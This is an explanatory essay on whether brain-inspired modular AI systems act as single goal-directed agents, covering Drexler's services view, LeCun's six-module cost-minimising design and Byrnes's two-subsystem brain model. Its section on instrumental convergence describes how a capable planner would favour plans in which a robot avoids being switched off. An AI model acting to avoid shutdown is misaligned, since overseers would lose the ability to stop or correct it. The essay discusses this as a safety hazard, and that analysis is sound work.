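# Brain-inspired modular AI architectures that act as single goal-directed agents

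## What modules, services and agents are

An AI system with a brain-inspired modular architecture divides its work among separate parts, roughly as the brain does. One part interprets sensory input, another predicts what will happen next, another evaluates outcomes and another chooses actions. Some researchers think such designs are the most likely route to AI with the general abilities of a person. An essay in the magazine Asterisk points out that developers do not train today's large language models this way. Robots and game-playing programs, however, already use several of the same components.

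A system of specialised parts can act as a single agent. A person has a visual cortex, a hippocampus and a hypothalamus, and still crosses town to collect a parcel as one agent. This is awkward for a safety argument that brain-inspired designs invite. The argument is that the brain has specialised parts, so advanced AI may well have them too, and that such a system will behave like a collection of limited services, each of which does its own job and then stops. Few people would dispute the premise about the brain, and the second step claims only a possibility, so the dispute is over whether a system with specialised parts will behave like a collection of limited services.

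### The four terms

A module is a part of a system with its own function and a defined interface to the other parts. For example, a robot that delivers parcels on a university campus might have a perception module that takes in camera images and outputs an estimate of the robot's position and the obstacles in its way. Engineers can replace this module without changing the rest of the system if the new one accepts the same inputs and produces the same kind of output.

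A service is a system that performs a delimited task on request and returns a result. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applies this software engineering term to AI and describes services as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client may be a person or another program. A service typically delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, finishes when it returns the translated text, even if translating it well required extensive knowledge of history or chemistry. Drexler also uses the term for parts of a machine, such as the planning, perception and guidance systems that provide services to a self-driving car's other components. By that usage, every module in the delivery robot is a service provider. Much of the inference's appeal comes from how harmless the robot's parts seem when they are listed as services.

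An agent is a system that selects actions for their expected effect on an objective, which is the quantity it uses to rank possible actions or plans. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test of whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block the water, but it would do nothing different in a wider pipe, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this test, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

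In their smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Going right therefore yields the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter swaps the two cheese probabilities and the mouse has a chance to learn of the change, left becomes the better choice and an agent switches. A mechanism that always runs right does not switch, although it behaved the same as the agent before the swap. Identifying an agent can therefore require changing the consequences of a system's actions and checking whether its behavior changes in response.

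Kenton and colleagues list several alternative definitions of an agent. One, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, covers anything whose behaviour we can usefully understand as the pursuit of an objective, which includes many ordinary machines. A much more demanding one, from Richard Ngo, includes self-awareness, planning and coherence, and may exclude most of those machines. Selection for expected effect falls somewhere between the two and is fairly easy to apply to a system that plans, because the system computes the expected effects explicitly and an engineer can inspect that computation.

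A system can be both a service and an agent. The LessWrong forum's entry *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts AI services with agents that carry out open-ended goals over an unbounded period, which leaves out many systems in between. A robot that delivers one parcel and then parks, for example, provides a delimited service and also selects its actions for their expected effect. Drexler counts agents as one class of service-providing product. For safety, then, the label matters less than the scope and duration of the system's objective.

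### Internal structure and overall direction

The inference conflates the question of how a system is divided internally with the question of what result the whole system's behaviour tends towards.

A heating system has a thermometer, a switch, a boiler and a pump. Each has a narrow function, and together they hold a room near a set temperature, which none does alone. The system is a borderline case of an agent. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions had different effects. An existing thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. It passes if one includes the process that created it, because its designers would have built a different device had they known of the change. Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on most programs that learn by trial and error,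 because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished program, once frozen, generally does not. Much of a simple system's goal-directedness may therefore come from the process that made it.

A company can be made up of specialised services and still act as a single agent. The payroll office pays salaries, the purchasing office buys supplies and the legal office reviews contracts, each on request and within a budget, while the company as a whole sets prices and opens and closes branches to make a profit. A shopping street has just as many specialised parts, but its actions as a whole are not chosen by profit or any other measure. A lack of internal divisions also doesn't determine whether a system is an agent, since one undivided neural network may only translate sentences while another plays a game to win.

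A system's diagram may also not show everything the system contains. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that if an agent's choices stay close to optimal under every local change in how its environment works, one can reconstruct the environment's causal structure from those choices alone. The agent has therefore learned something equivalent in information to a causal model, even if its diagram has no component with that name. The better the agent performs, the more accurate this model must be.

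In the delivery robot, the perception module returns a map, a prediction module returns the likely results of a movement, an evaluation module returns a number and a control module returns a command to the wheels. Each task takes only a moment, but the robot repeats the cycle all day and ranks its options by the same quantity every time. This persistence is a property of the loop, so inspecting any single module would not reveal it.

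Kenton and colleagues describe a general pattern in advanced learning systems, in which components that are not agents can together form a goal-directed whole. A system is therefore not necessarily bounded just because every part of it is. Many systems with bounded parts could still be bounded as wholes, including most of those worth building. This is closer to what Drexler defends, since he accepts that someone could combine services into a unitary agent.

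### Learning and planning

The designs in dispute borrow heavily from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. A reward is a number that the system receives after a step and learns to maximise. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the system learns to minimise it. The delivery robot's designers might set a reward for each parcel that reaches the right door and a cost for each collision. A policy is the rule that links each situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action.

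Reward often arrives too late to guide individual steps. The robot gets no reward for entering a lift, even though it can't deliver a parcel to the third floor without doing so. A value function addresses this by estimating the total reward that the system can expect from a given state onwards. A state that brings no reward can still have a high value. For example, a robot gets no reward while on its charger, but a full battery makes many deliveries possible. A critic is a trained module that computes this kind of estimate for future reward or future cost.

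Actor-critic learning trains a critic together with an actor, the module that proposes and chooses actions. Suppose that the robot moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. The learning algorithm computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V is the critic's estimate, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A positive δ means that the step turned out better than the critic had predicted. The algorithm then raises V(s) slightly and makes the actor more likely to repeat its action in that state; a negative δ has the reverse effects. Over many trips, the value of a completed delivery spreads backwards to the lift, the corridor and the loading bay. These prediction errors are one of the firmer links between AI and neuroscience, because the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel them, as Asterisk recounts.

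A world model is the module that predicts how the world will change, including in response to actions. It lets a system simulate an action before taking it. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) contrasts a self-driving system, which may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a turn too fast ends badly, with a human driver, who can predict the skid from a general understanding of physics. A good world model also has to predict more than one possible future. In an example from Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a driver slows down at an intersection in case another car ignores the stop sign.

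Model-predictive control uses a world model to plan. LeCun traces the use of such forward models in control engineering to the 1950s. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model simulates the states that would follow, and the system adds up the costs:

J = c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … + c(s_H) + V(s_H)

In this formula, c is the cost of a predicted state, H is the number of steps in the simulation, and V is the critic's estimate of the cost still to come after the last step. The system looks for the action sequence with the lowest J, carries out only its first action, and then plans again from the resulting state. If a cleaner has blocked the corridor in the meantime, the robot's next plan takes another route.

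J is an objective in the sense defined above, so a system that works this way is an agent by construction, however many modules take part in the calculation. How bounded the agent is depends largely on c and V. A short simulation does not necessarily make the objective short-sighted, because the critic's estimate may cover everything after it.

### Two hazards of pursuing an objective

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with many different goals to use the same means. A robot rewarded only for deliveries has reason to keep its battery charged, even though the battery isn't part of its objective, and so does a robot that mops floors or patrols the car park. Avoiding shutdown is a less welcome example. A plan in which someone switches the robot off before all the parcels are delivered scores badly, so a capable enough planner would favour plans in which the robot stays on. Kenton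 and colleagues give resource acquisition and self-preservation as the usual examples.

A designer can also build such a motive in deliberately. LeCun lists full energy supplies among the conditions that a hard-wired drive might favour. A robot with this drive may behave just like one that recharges only to serve its main objective, but the designer can find and adjust the hard-wired drive, while the instrumental motive is not in the list of drives and returns whenever it would serve the main objective. Drexler links instrumental motives to final goals that have indefinite scope and concern the indefinite future, and he holds that a bounded task need not produce them. The one-parcel robot, for example, has little use for a second battery. Drexler allows, however, that organisations that use AI services may eagerly pursue instrumental goals even when the services do not.

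The other hazard is that learned modules can fail on inputs unlike their training data. LeCun wrote in 2022 that, to be reliable, machine-learning systems needed enough training trials for even the rarest combinations of situations to come up often. Suppose that the delivery robot learned to drive on dry paths and meets ice for the first time. Its world model may predict normal braking, and its critic may assign an ordinary value to a slope that is now dangerous. Planning can make matters worse, because a search for the lowest predicted cost tends to pick plans whose cost the modules underestimate. The robot is then still good at minimising its predicted cost, but that cost no longer reflects what its designers intended. Kenton and colleagues have this in mind when they warn that goal-directed behaviour can become pathological outside the conditions that designers anticipated.

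### The three positions

Drexler, who wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers human learning a misleading model for AI development and does not argue from the brain. He holds that a growing set of AI services can match and exceed human ability across all tasks without needing a single agent above them. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he published his proposal, describes an agent whose six modules act to minimise one cost. He expects the hard-wired part of that cost to determine the nature of the agent's behaviour. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, divides the brain into a large part that learns and a small innate part that steers the learning. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, he writes that he expects AI built on the same plan to share many safety-relevant features with actor-critic learning that uses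 a world model.

LeCun and Byrnes agree on much, and both describe a single agent made up of many modules. Drexler disagrees with them about whether advanced AI needs to take that form. LeCun and Byrnes differ on how to control the agent. LeCun relies on a cost function that engineers design by hand, while Byrnes regards the design of safe innate drives as an unsolved problem. Evidence from existing systems could help resolve some of the disagreement, particularly over whether modules keep the roles shown in the diagram once they are trained together. The practical question is which limits on memory, running time or the authority to act would keep the delivery robot from doing anything other than delivering parcels.

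## LeCun's design of six modules serving one cost

LeCun published his design in June 2022 as a position paper on OpenReview, a site where researchers post and review papers. He wrote that other researchers had already proposed almost all of its ideas in some form, and he offered the paper as a way to combine them into a consistent whole. He wanted a machine driven by internal objectives rather than by hard-wired programs, human supervision or external rewards.

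The modules exchange vectors of numbers, and LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, so the system can work backwards through them to calculate how a small change in a planned action would change the final cost. For example, the delivery robot might calculate that driving through a doorway 0.1 metres per second more slowly would lower the predicted cost by 0.02. The actor can then adjust the plan in that direction and calculate again, which is usually much faster than trying many unrelated plans.

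### How the modules divide the work

The perception module turns sensor signals into an estimate of the current state of the world. It should extract only what the task requires. For example, a robot looking for room 312 needs the door numbers and can ignore the posters between the doors. The world model predicts the results of proposed actions and also fills in what the sensors missed, such as the part of a corridor behind an open door. LeCun suggests giving the agent a separate, simpler model of its own body, because the effect of a motor command on a wheel is much easier to predict than the behavior of people in a corridor.

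The cost module takes a real or predicted state and returns a single number, which LeCun calls the energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and scores how bad the state is at that moment. The other part, the critic, learns to estimate future intrinsic cost.

The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs. LeCun suggests an associative memory, which compares a query with stored keys and returns a blend of the entries that match best. A small event then changes only a few entries. In his example, when someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms change.

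The actor proposes sequences of actions and sends commands to the motors. The configurator receives signals from all the other modules and sets up those modules for the current task, for instance by directing perception towards certain objects or by changing the weight of each part of the cost.

The table lists the inputs and outputs of each module, with the two parts of the cost module on separate rows.

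| Module | Input | Output | Training | Brain structures in LeCun's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Signals from all other modules; the task | Settings for the other modules, including cost weights and subgoals | Left open | Prefrontal areas for executive control and attention |
| Perception | Sensor signals | Estimate of the current state | Trained | Sensory cortex and some association areas |
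| World model | Current state; proposed actions | Missing parts of the current state; predicted future states | Trained, largely by predicting what it will observe | Parts of the prefrontal cortex |
| Intrinsic cost | Real or predicted state | Immediate cost | None (hard-wired) | Reward structures of the basal ganglia, including the amygdala |
| Critic | Real or predicted state | Estimate of future intrinsic cost | Trained on remembered states and costs | Prefrontal areas for reward prediction |
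| Short-term memory | States and their costs | Retrieved states and costs | Contents change constantly; exact mechanism left open | Hippocampus |
| Actor | Current state; effect of each action on the cost | Proposed action sequences; motor commands | Policy part trained; planning part is a search procedure | Premotor cortex |

LeCun did not design the architecture as a model of the brain, and he calls the comparison "somewhat speculative". The prefrontal cortex appears in three of the seven rows, so the modules do not match brain areas very closely.

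In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, LeCun (2022) hypothesizes that people have a single world-model engine, somewhere in the prefrontal cortex, which they reconfigure for each situation. He gives his agent the same arrangement, which lets it reuse knowledge across tasks. For example, a robot that learns about doors while delivering parcels can use that knowledge when it collects empty crates. The disadvantage is that the agent can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun describes such tasks as deliberate or "conscious".

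### A cost made of many terms

The cost of a state s is the sum of an intrinsic part and a trainable part, which is the critic:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)

TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Each ICᵢ is a hard-wired drive, and uᵢ is its weight. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms that rise with excessive force on the body, dangerous heat or chemicals, heavy power consumption and low energy reserves. He also lists drives to stand up and walk, seek human company, find people's pain unpleasant and explore new situations. Each TCⱼ is a learned term with weight vⱼ. It may predict the future value of one of the drives or measure how far the agent is from a subgoal. The configurator sets both groups of weights.

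The weights let the cost module combine quantities such as power use and delay into one number, so the system can compare any two plans. Without the weights, the system couldn't determine whether the power saved by a slower plan is worth the delay.

LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification may alter the intrinsic cost, because he wants to prevent a gradual drift towards bad behaviour. The configurator can still change the weights uᵢ, so each drive's influence on behaviour can vary even though the way it measures the state is fixed. LeCun would restrict the configurator to simple reweighting of the intrinsic terms, since more complex changes could make the basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails. Even simple reweighting could switch a drive off if the configurator were allowed to set its weight to zero.

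The critic learns from the short-term memory, which stores each state s_τ with its time τ and its intrinsic cost. In the simplest version, the training procedure retrieves one of these states and the intrinsic cost a certain time d later. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error:

L = ‖IC(s_τ₊d) − TC(s_τ)‖²

Suppose the robot leaves for the far side of the campus at noon with a half-full battery. The critic predicts a cost of 0.3 for one o'clock, but the intrinsic cost then is 0.8. The loss is (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25, and training moves the prediction for similar states up towards 0.8. When the robot next considers this trip, its evaluation will take the low battery into account from the start.

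This version of the critic predicts the cost at a single later moment. LeCun also mentions versions that predict discounted future costs, which are closer to the value functions of reinforcement learning. The stored states may come from simulations as well as from experience, so the critic can learn from trips the robot never made, though any errors in the simulations also affect what it learns.

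*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises the design for making the critic depend on a memory that has no forgetting policy, no time index and no way to consolidate its contents. The point about time seems overstated, since LeCun's memory stores a time with every state and can use it to retrieve that state. A trained critic can also score a new state without retrieving anything from memory. The lack of a forgetting policy is a more serious gap, because a robot that discards the wrong episodes can't learn from them later.

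In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, and the system learns what a state is worth only by reaching it. LeCun puts the cost function inside the agent, so the agent can apply it to states it has only imagined. He considers his proposal closer to optimal control, which computes the best actions from a model and a known cost, than to reinforcement learning. He also expects such agents to have the equivalent of emotions, with pain corresponding to a high intrinsic cost and fear to the critic's prediction of one.

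### Planning in seven steps

LeCun calls deliberate planning Mode-2, by analogy with the slow "System 2" thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. One episode has seven steps:

1. **Perception.** The perception module estimates the current state s[0], and the cost module computes and stores its cost.
2. **Action proposal.** The actor proposes a first sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
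3. **Simulation.** The world model predicts each state from the one before it: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. **Evaluation.** The cost module adds up C(s[t]) over all the predicted states.
5. **Planning.** The actor changes the sequence to lower this total. It may need to repeat steps 2 to 5 many times.
6. **Acting.** The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors.
7. **Memory.** The short-term memory stores the states and costs, which later serve to train the critic.

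The cycle then repeats, as in ordinary model-predictive control, but the agent learns its world model and part of its cost. LeCun's total includes the critic's estimate at every predicted state, whereas the textbook formula adds it only once, at the end. If the critic predicts the same problem at several steps, the total can therefore count it several times.

Step 5 is easiest when a small change in the actions produces a small change in the cost, as with steering and speed. For a choice between separate options, such as two lifts, LeCun suggests other search methods, including dynamic programming and the tree search that many game-playing programs use. He does not commit to any one method and acknowledges that the search may be very difficult in practice.

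LeCun's world model represents what it can't predict as a latent variable, an extra input whose value the agent doesn't know. For the robot, one value might mean that the lift is working and another that it is out of order. If each step has k possible values, t steps have k^t possible futures (1,024 for two values and ten steps), so the planner has to ignore most of them. It can choose the plan with the lowest average cost, or add a penalty for plans whose cost varies widely. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2023) adds the option of planning for the worst case.

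### One weight changes the robot's plan

Suppose the delivery robot is carrying a parcel and its battery is fairly low. The configurator has given it a cost with two terms. The first is hunger, an intrinsic term that has weight u and rises as the battery runs down. The second is a subgoal in the trainable part of the cost, which has weight v and equals 1 until the parcel is delivered and 0 afterwards. The actor has two plans, and the world model simulates each over three steps.

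| | Hunger at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Undelivered at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Total cost with u = 1, v = 1.5 | Total cost with u = 2, v = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 1, 0, 0 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Recharge first | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 1, 1, 0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

If the robot delivers at once, its hunger adds up to 2.1 and the parcel is undelivered for one step. If it recharges first, its hunger adds up to 0.7 and the parcel is undelivered for two steps. With u = 1, the total is 2.1 + 1.5 = 3.6 for delivering first and 0.7 + 3.0 = 3.7 for recharging first, so the robot delivers. With u = 2, the hunger terms double and the totals become 4.2 + 1.5 = 5.7 and 1.4 + 3.0 = 4.4, so the robot recharges.

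The choice depends only on the ratio of the weights. Recharging first saves 1.4 units of hunger but adds one step of delay, so the robot delivers first whenever v is more than 1.4 times u. With v at 1.5, the plan changes when u passes about 1.07. A very small adjustment by the configurator can therefore reverse the robot's behaviour, but only when two plans are nearly equal.

The new weight changes what every module works on. The actor turns the robot towards the charger, so the camera records a different corridor. The world model predicts movements along that corridor, the memory fills with episodes of charging, and the critic later trains on them. The configurator may also prime the perception module to detect the charging station. Each module performs the same function as before, and nobody has had to instruct the modules individually.

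The three-step total leaves out everything that happens afterwards, which the critic can help estimate. The robot ends with a hunger of 0.9 if it delivers first and 0.4 if it recharges first. Suppose another critic term, with a weight of 1, estimates the hunger still to come at 1.0 and 0.5 respectively. With u back at 1, the totals rise to 4.6 and 4.2, so the robot now recharges first. Its behaviour has changed because the system has learned something about the future, although its drives and their weights are the same as in the first calculation.

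### Turning plans into habits

Planning every movement would be slow, and it would occupy the only world model. LeCun therefore adds a reactive mode, Mode-1, which resembles Kahneman's fast "System 1". A policy module inside the actor converts the current state directly into an action:

a[0] = A(s[0])

The system acts without first using the world model or the cost. It still computes and stores the cost of the state, and it can improve the world model by predicting the next state and comparing the prediction with what happens.

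The policy module could in principle learn by trial and error. However, the system can't calculate backwards through the real world as it can through its own modules, so it would have to try many slightly different actions and observe the results. LeCun describes this as slow and potentially dangerous. His alternative is to let the planner teach the policy. The system first plans in Mode-2 and obtains a good sequence of actions, which LeCun writes as ǎ[0] to ǎ[T]. It then adjusts the policy module to reduce the difference between its own output and the planned action:

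D(ǎ[t], A(s[t]))

LeCun calls this compiling a skill. For example, the robot might plan its first fifty trips through a heavy swing door and then pass through it by habit. An agent can run several policy modules at once, each for different tasks, so the robot could drive along a familiar corridor while it plans its next delivery. A policy can also give the planner a good first proposal, which shortens the search.

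Recent work on this family of planners aims at the same saving. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) modifies a hierarchical planner that starts with 25 to 800 candidate action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. The paper replaces these rounds with a single pass that proposes several plans and selects the best. Because the system still compares plans before it acts, it falls between Mode-2 and a pure habit.

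A habit reflects the cost at the time the system formed it. Suppose the robot learned to deliver first while u was 1. If the configurator raises u to 2, the planner's choice changes immediately, but the policy module still makes the robot deliver first until the configurator adjusts the module or the robot plans and trains again. LeCun allows the configurator to adjust policies but does not explain how it would detect which ones are out of date.

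A policy module alone would therefore fail Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, but the larger system would pass because it can detect the rising cost, return to planning and retrain the policy.

### Predicting only what the planner needs

A camera image of a corridor contains far more detail than a delivery robot can use, and much of it is impossible to predict. LeCun's world model therefore doesn't predict images. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, one encoder turns the present observation x into a compact representation s_x, and another turns a later observation y into s_y. A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x, with a latent variable z for whatever the present doesn't reveal. The prediction error is the distance between the two representations:

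D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

In LeCun's example, a car approaches a fork in the road. The representation may keep the car's position and speed and omit the trees beside the road, while z indicates whether the car turns left or right. Training would go wrong if the encoders produced the same numbers for every image, because the predictions would be perfectly accurate but useless. LeCun therefore also trains the encoders to retain as much information about their inputs as possible.

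During planning, the cost module therefore receives only the representation. If the encoder has learned to omit the shine of a wet floor, a drive that penalises slipping cannot respond to the hazard until the robot starts to slide.

A single level of prediction works poorly for long tasks. According to *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner can become trapped in options that look good at first, and over many steps its errors accumulate while the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. LeCun's solution is to stack several JEPAs. The lower levels predict details over short periods, and the higher levels predict further ahead with less detail.

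In LeCun's design, a high-level action is a condition that the level below must satisfy, not a motor command. A cost at the lower level measures how far the state is from satisfying that condition. LeCun's example is a journey from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris, and the first step in its plan is to get to the airport. The next level then minimises the distance to the airport by planning to go down to the street and take a taxi. Similarly, the delivery robot's top level might require it to be at the lift in two minutes, and the level below would steer towards the lift.

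Each level therefore has its own objective, but that objective comes from the level above. A lower level can be very good at reaching the lift without containing any information about the parcel. Viewed separately, it looks like a service with a short, limited task, and only the top level contains the reason for that task.

In 2022 LeCun described hierarchical planning as largely unsolved. In *H-JEPA*, which LeCun co-wrote, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained such a hierarchy as a whole and raised success in a simulated maze from 18% with one level to 73% with three. Their planner minimises the distance to a goal the experimenters supply, so the result supports the planning part of the 2022 design but provides little evidence about the intrinsic cost or the configurator.

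### The unfinished configurator

LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal. He suggests that if the other modules are transformers, the type of network used in language models, the configurator could influence them by adding extra inputs that change how they process everything else. He leaves for future work how it would learn to divide a complex task into subgoals that the agent can achieve one at a time. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* repeats an earlier critic's complaint that the module is underspecified, which is hard to dispute because LeCun says much the same.

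In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) later proposed one possible way to train a controller like the configurator. In their architecture, System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting and System M switches between them. They suggest learning System M and the starting states of the other two together, with an outer optimisation loop inspired by evolution. However, System M manages how the agent learns, whereas the configurator mainly sets up the agent for a task.

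LeCun writes that the configurator prepares the modules "given a task to be executed", but he does not specify where the task comes from. The source matters for the comparison between services and agents, because the configurator determines which objective the planner works on at any moment. If a dispatcher assigns each parcel to a robot and the configurator only translates the request into weights, the robot is fairly close to a service. If the configurator chooses tasks itself to reduce the intrinsic cost over the coming months, the robot has a long-term objective, and handling parcels is only part of it.

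In the second arrangement, the designer would also have to hard-wire a drive that rewards the robot for completing assigned tasks. The undelivered term in the calculation above is a subgoal, and if hunger were the only drive, the configurator would give it a weight of zero. LeCun's examples include a similar drive, which lowers the cost when the agent fulfils a particular program. Meta AI's description of the intrinsic cost also includes costs specific to the task at hand.

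### Why the design is an agent

LeCun states that the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise the intrinsic cost over the long run, and that it acts to stay in states where the average energy is as low as possible. Mode-2 ranks plans by their predicted effect on this cost, so the system is an agent by design.

LeCun compares four ways to determine what a machine does. Engineers can program each behaviour explicitly, define an objective and let the machine find the behaviour, train it to copy an expert's actions, or have it infer the objective that the expert seems to be pursuing. He prefers defining an objective to programming each behaviour, partly because it is less work and partly because a fixed behaviour may fail when conditions change, whereas an agent with an objective can find another way to satisfy it. Kenton and colleagues identify agents by this same capacity to adapt, which LeCun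 includes deliberately because it makes the machine more reliable.

Most of the learning has little to do with the cost. The world model contains most of the agent's knowledge and learns mainly by predicting observations. LeCun therefore argues that reward plays a relatively minor role in training. Such a world model could serve a weather forecaster or a film studio just as well as a robot. It becomes part of an agent when the actor uses its predictions to choose between plans, based on how the cost module scores them. The share of a system devoted to neutral prediction is therefore a poor guide to whether the whole system pursues a goal.

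The configurator can change the weights many times a day, which raises the question of whether the robot remains one agent. On LeCun's account, the hard-wired drives persist through these changes and are never permanently satisfied. When the robot has delivered its last parcel, the undelivered term falls to zero, but the battery keeps draining and the hunger term keeps rising. If the designers have also included LeCun's curiosity drive, the robot has a reason to explore parts of the building where nobody has sent it after its deliveries are done.

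## Byrnes's account of a learning system steered by innate drives

LeCun's cost module has a hard-wired part that must score states in a representation the system learns. An engineer writes a robot's hunger term before training, without knowing which numbers in the representation will later stand for a flat battery. A voltmeter can measure the battery's present charge, but a planner must also score states it has only simulated. Steven Byrnes thinks the same problem arose in evolution, because a genome fixes an animal's drives before the animal has learned anything. Much of his account of the brain explains how innate drives can still respond to learned ideas.

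Byrnes published the account in 2022 in a series of posts, which he revised in January 2026. He presents it as his current view, not the consensus of neuroscience. The preprint version, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. It argues that the source code of any AGI built on the brain's principles will have a slot for a reward function, and that what to put there is an open problem.

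### A large part that learns and a small part that does not

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes (2026) divides the brain by whether a region has to learn before it is useful. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest is the Steering Subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

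A companion post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026), defines the dividing line as whether a region learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs help the animal no more often than chance until experience has shaped them, like those of a neural network with random weights. Much about such a region can still be innate, including its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and the speed at which each area learns. Byrnes would say that the cortex learns from scratch even if 50,000 parts of it ran 50,000 different learning algorithms. His hypothesis rules out a cortical circuit that usefully recognises snakes before the animal has learned anything.

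Behaviour that an animal learns in this way can still be innate in the everyday sense. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but contains no instructions for singing one. A learning algorithm could learn to sing one by trial and error, and every bird of the species might end up with much the same song.

The Steering Subsystem contains the species' instincts as mostly fixed rules. For example, cold produces goosebumps, and a shortage of food produces hunger, lowers fertility and makes food more rewarding. Some rules send training signals to the Learning Subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified example, humans and squirrels have roughly similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards high social status. Experience can change the rules slightly. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive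 as it wins more fights, but this may need only one adjustable number, whereas the Learning Subsystem has billions or trillions.

### Two sets of senses

A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird coming down. A detector in the mouse's brainstem responds to such shapes and connects directly to a circuit that makes the mouse run away. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise the same pattern, but the genome couldn't connect the cortex to the escape circuit in advance, because which neurons represent the pattern depends on what the mouse has seen. Learning the connection by trial and error would also be dangerous, because the first mistake would usually kill the mouse.

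Hard-wired senses have the opposite weakness, because evolution could not have produced a detector for the smell of one particular tree, even though an animal may benefit from remembering it. The brain therefore sends most sensory signals to both subsystems. Signals from the eyes go to the visual cortex and to the superior colliculus in the brainstem, and taste signals go to the cortex and to a nucleus in the medulla. The neuroscientist David Linden cites this duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes defends it as good engineering in *Two subsystems*, and says he would build both kinds of sensory processing into an AGI. In the delivery robot, a bumper switch that cuts power to the wheels could fill the role of the superior colliculus, alongside the trained perception module.

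The two-part division resembles the triune-brain theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. In that theory, evolution stacked a limbic system on top of a reptilian brain and later added a neocortex. Byrnes calls the theory rubbish, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers half a billion years ago. He thinks a learning part and a steering part have existed side by side since then, and probably for longer, since fruit flies also send odour signals to two separate regions, one of which learns. MacLean's limbic system grouped the amygdala and hippocampus with the hypothalamus, but Byrnes separates them from the hypothalamus and puts them in the Learning Subsystem.

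On this view, intelligent animals differ from others mainly in how large the learning part of the brain is. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's.

### One cycle of thought

The subsystems work in a loop, and Byrnes compares them to two gears in a single machine. The cycle starts when the cortex, which he calls the Thought Generator in this role, produces a thought. He uses "thought" to mean whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, such as recalling a tune, noticing an itch or deciding to stand up. The senses and the world model limit which thoughts the cortex can produce. For example, a person at a desk in Boston can imagine diving off Madagascar but can't sincerely believe that it is happening.

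Trained predictors called Thought Assessors then convert the thought into a set of numbers. Byrnes places them mainly in the striatum and neighbouring areas, and suggests there may be hundreds or thousands. Each one receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem a fraction of a second ahead. For example, one may predict salivation, another goosebumps and another tears. The most important one predicts valence, Byrnes's term for the brain's overall estimate of whether the current thought is good or bad. He calls the full set of predictions the scorecard.

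Innate circuits in the Steering Subsystem combine the scorecard with information from their own senses, such as pain or hunger. They release hormones, trigger reflexes and compute the actual valence. Sometimes they pass on the assessor's guess unchanged, and sometimes they override it. Byrnes suspects that they can also do something in between, such as taking a weighted average:

V = (1 − w)G + wI

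V is the actual valence, G is the assessor's guess, I is the innate circuits' calculation, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of override.

If V is positive, the thought persists, grows stronger and can control the muscles. If V is negative, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another. Someone choosing between the gym and a café compares them by thinking of one and then the other. Byrnes argues that the comparison has to be sequential because each thought is a pattern across much of the cortex, and two patterns would interfere. LeCun's agent has a similar limit because it has only one world model. His planner, however, can calculate in which direction to change a plan, while the brain in Byrnes's model keeps or discards each thought as it comes.

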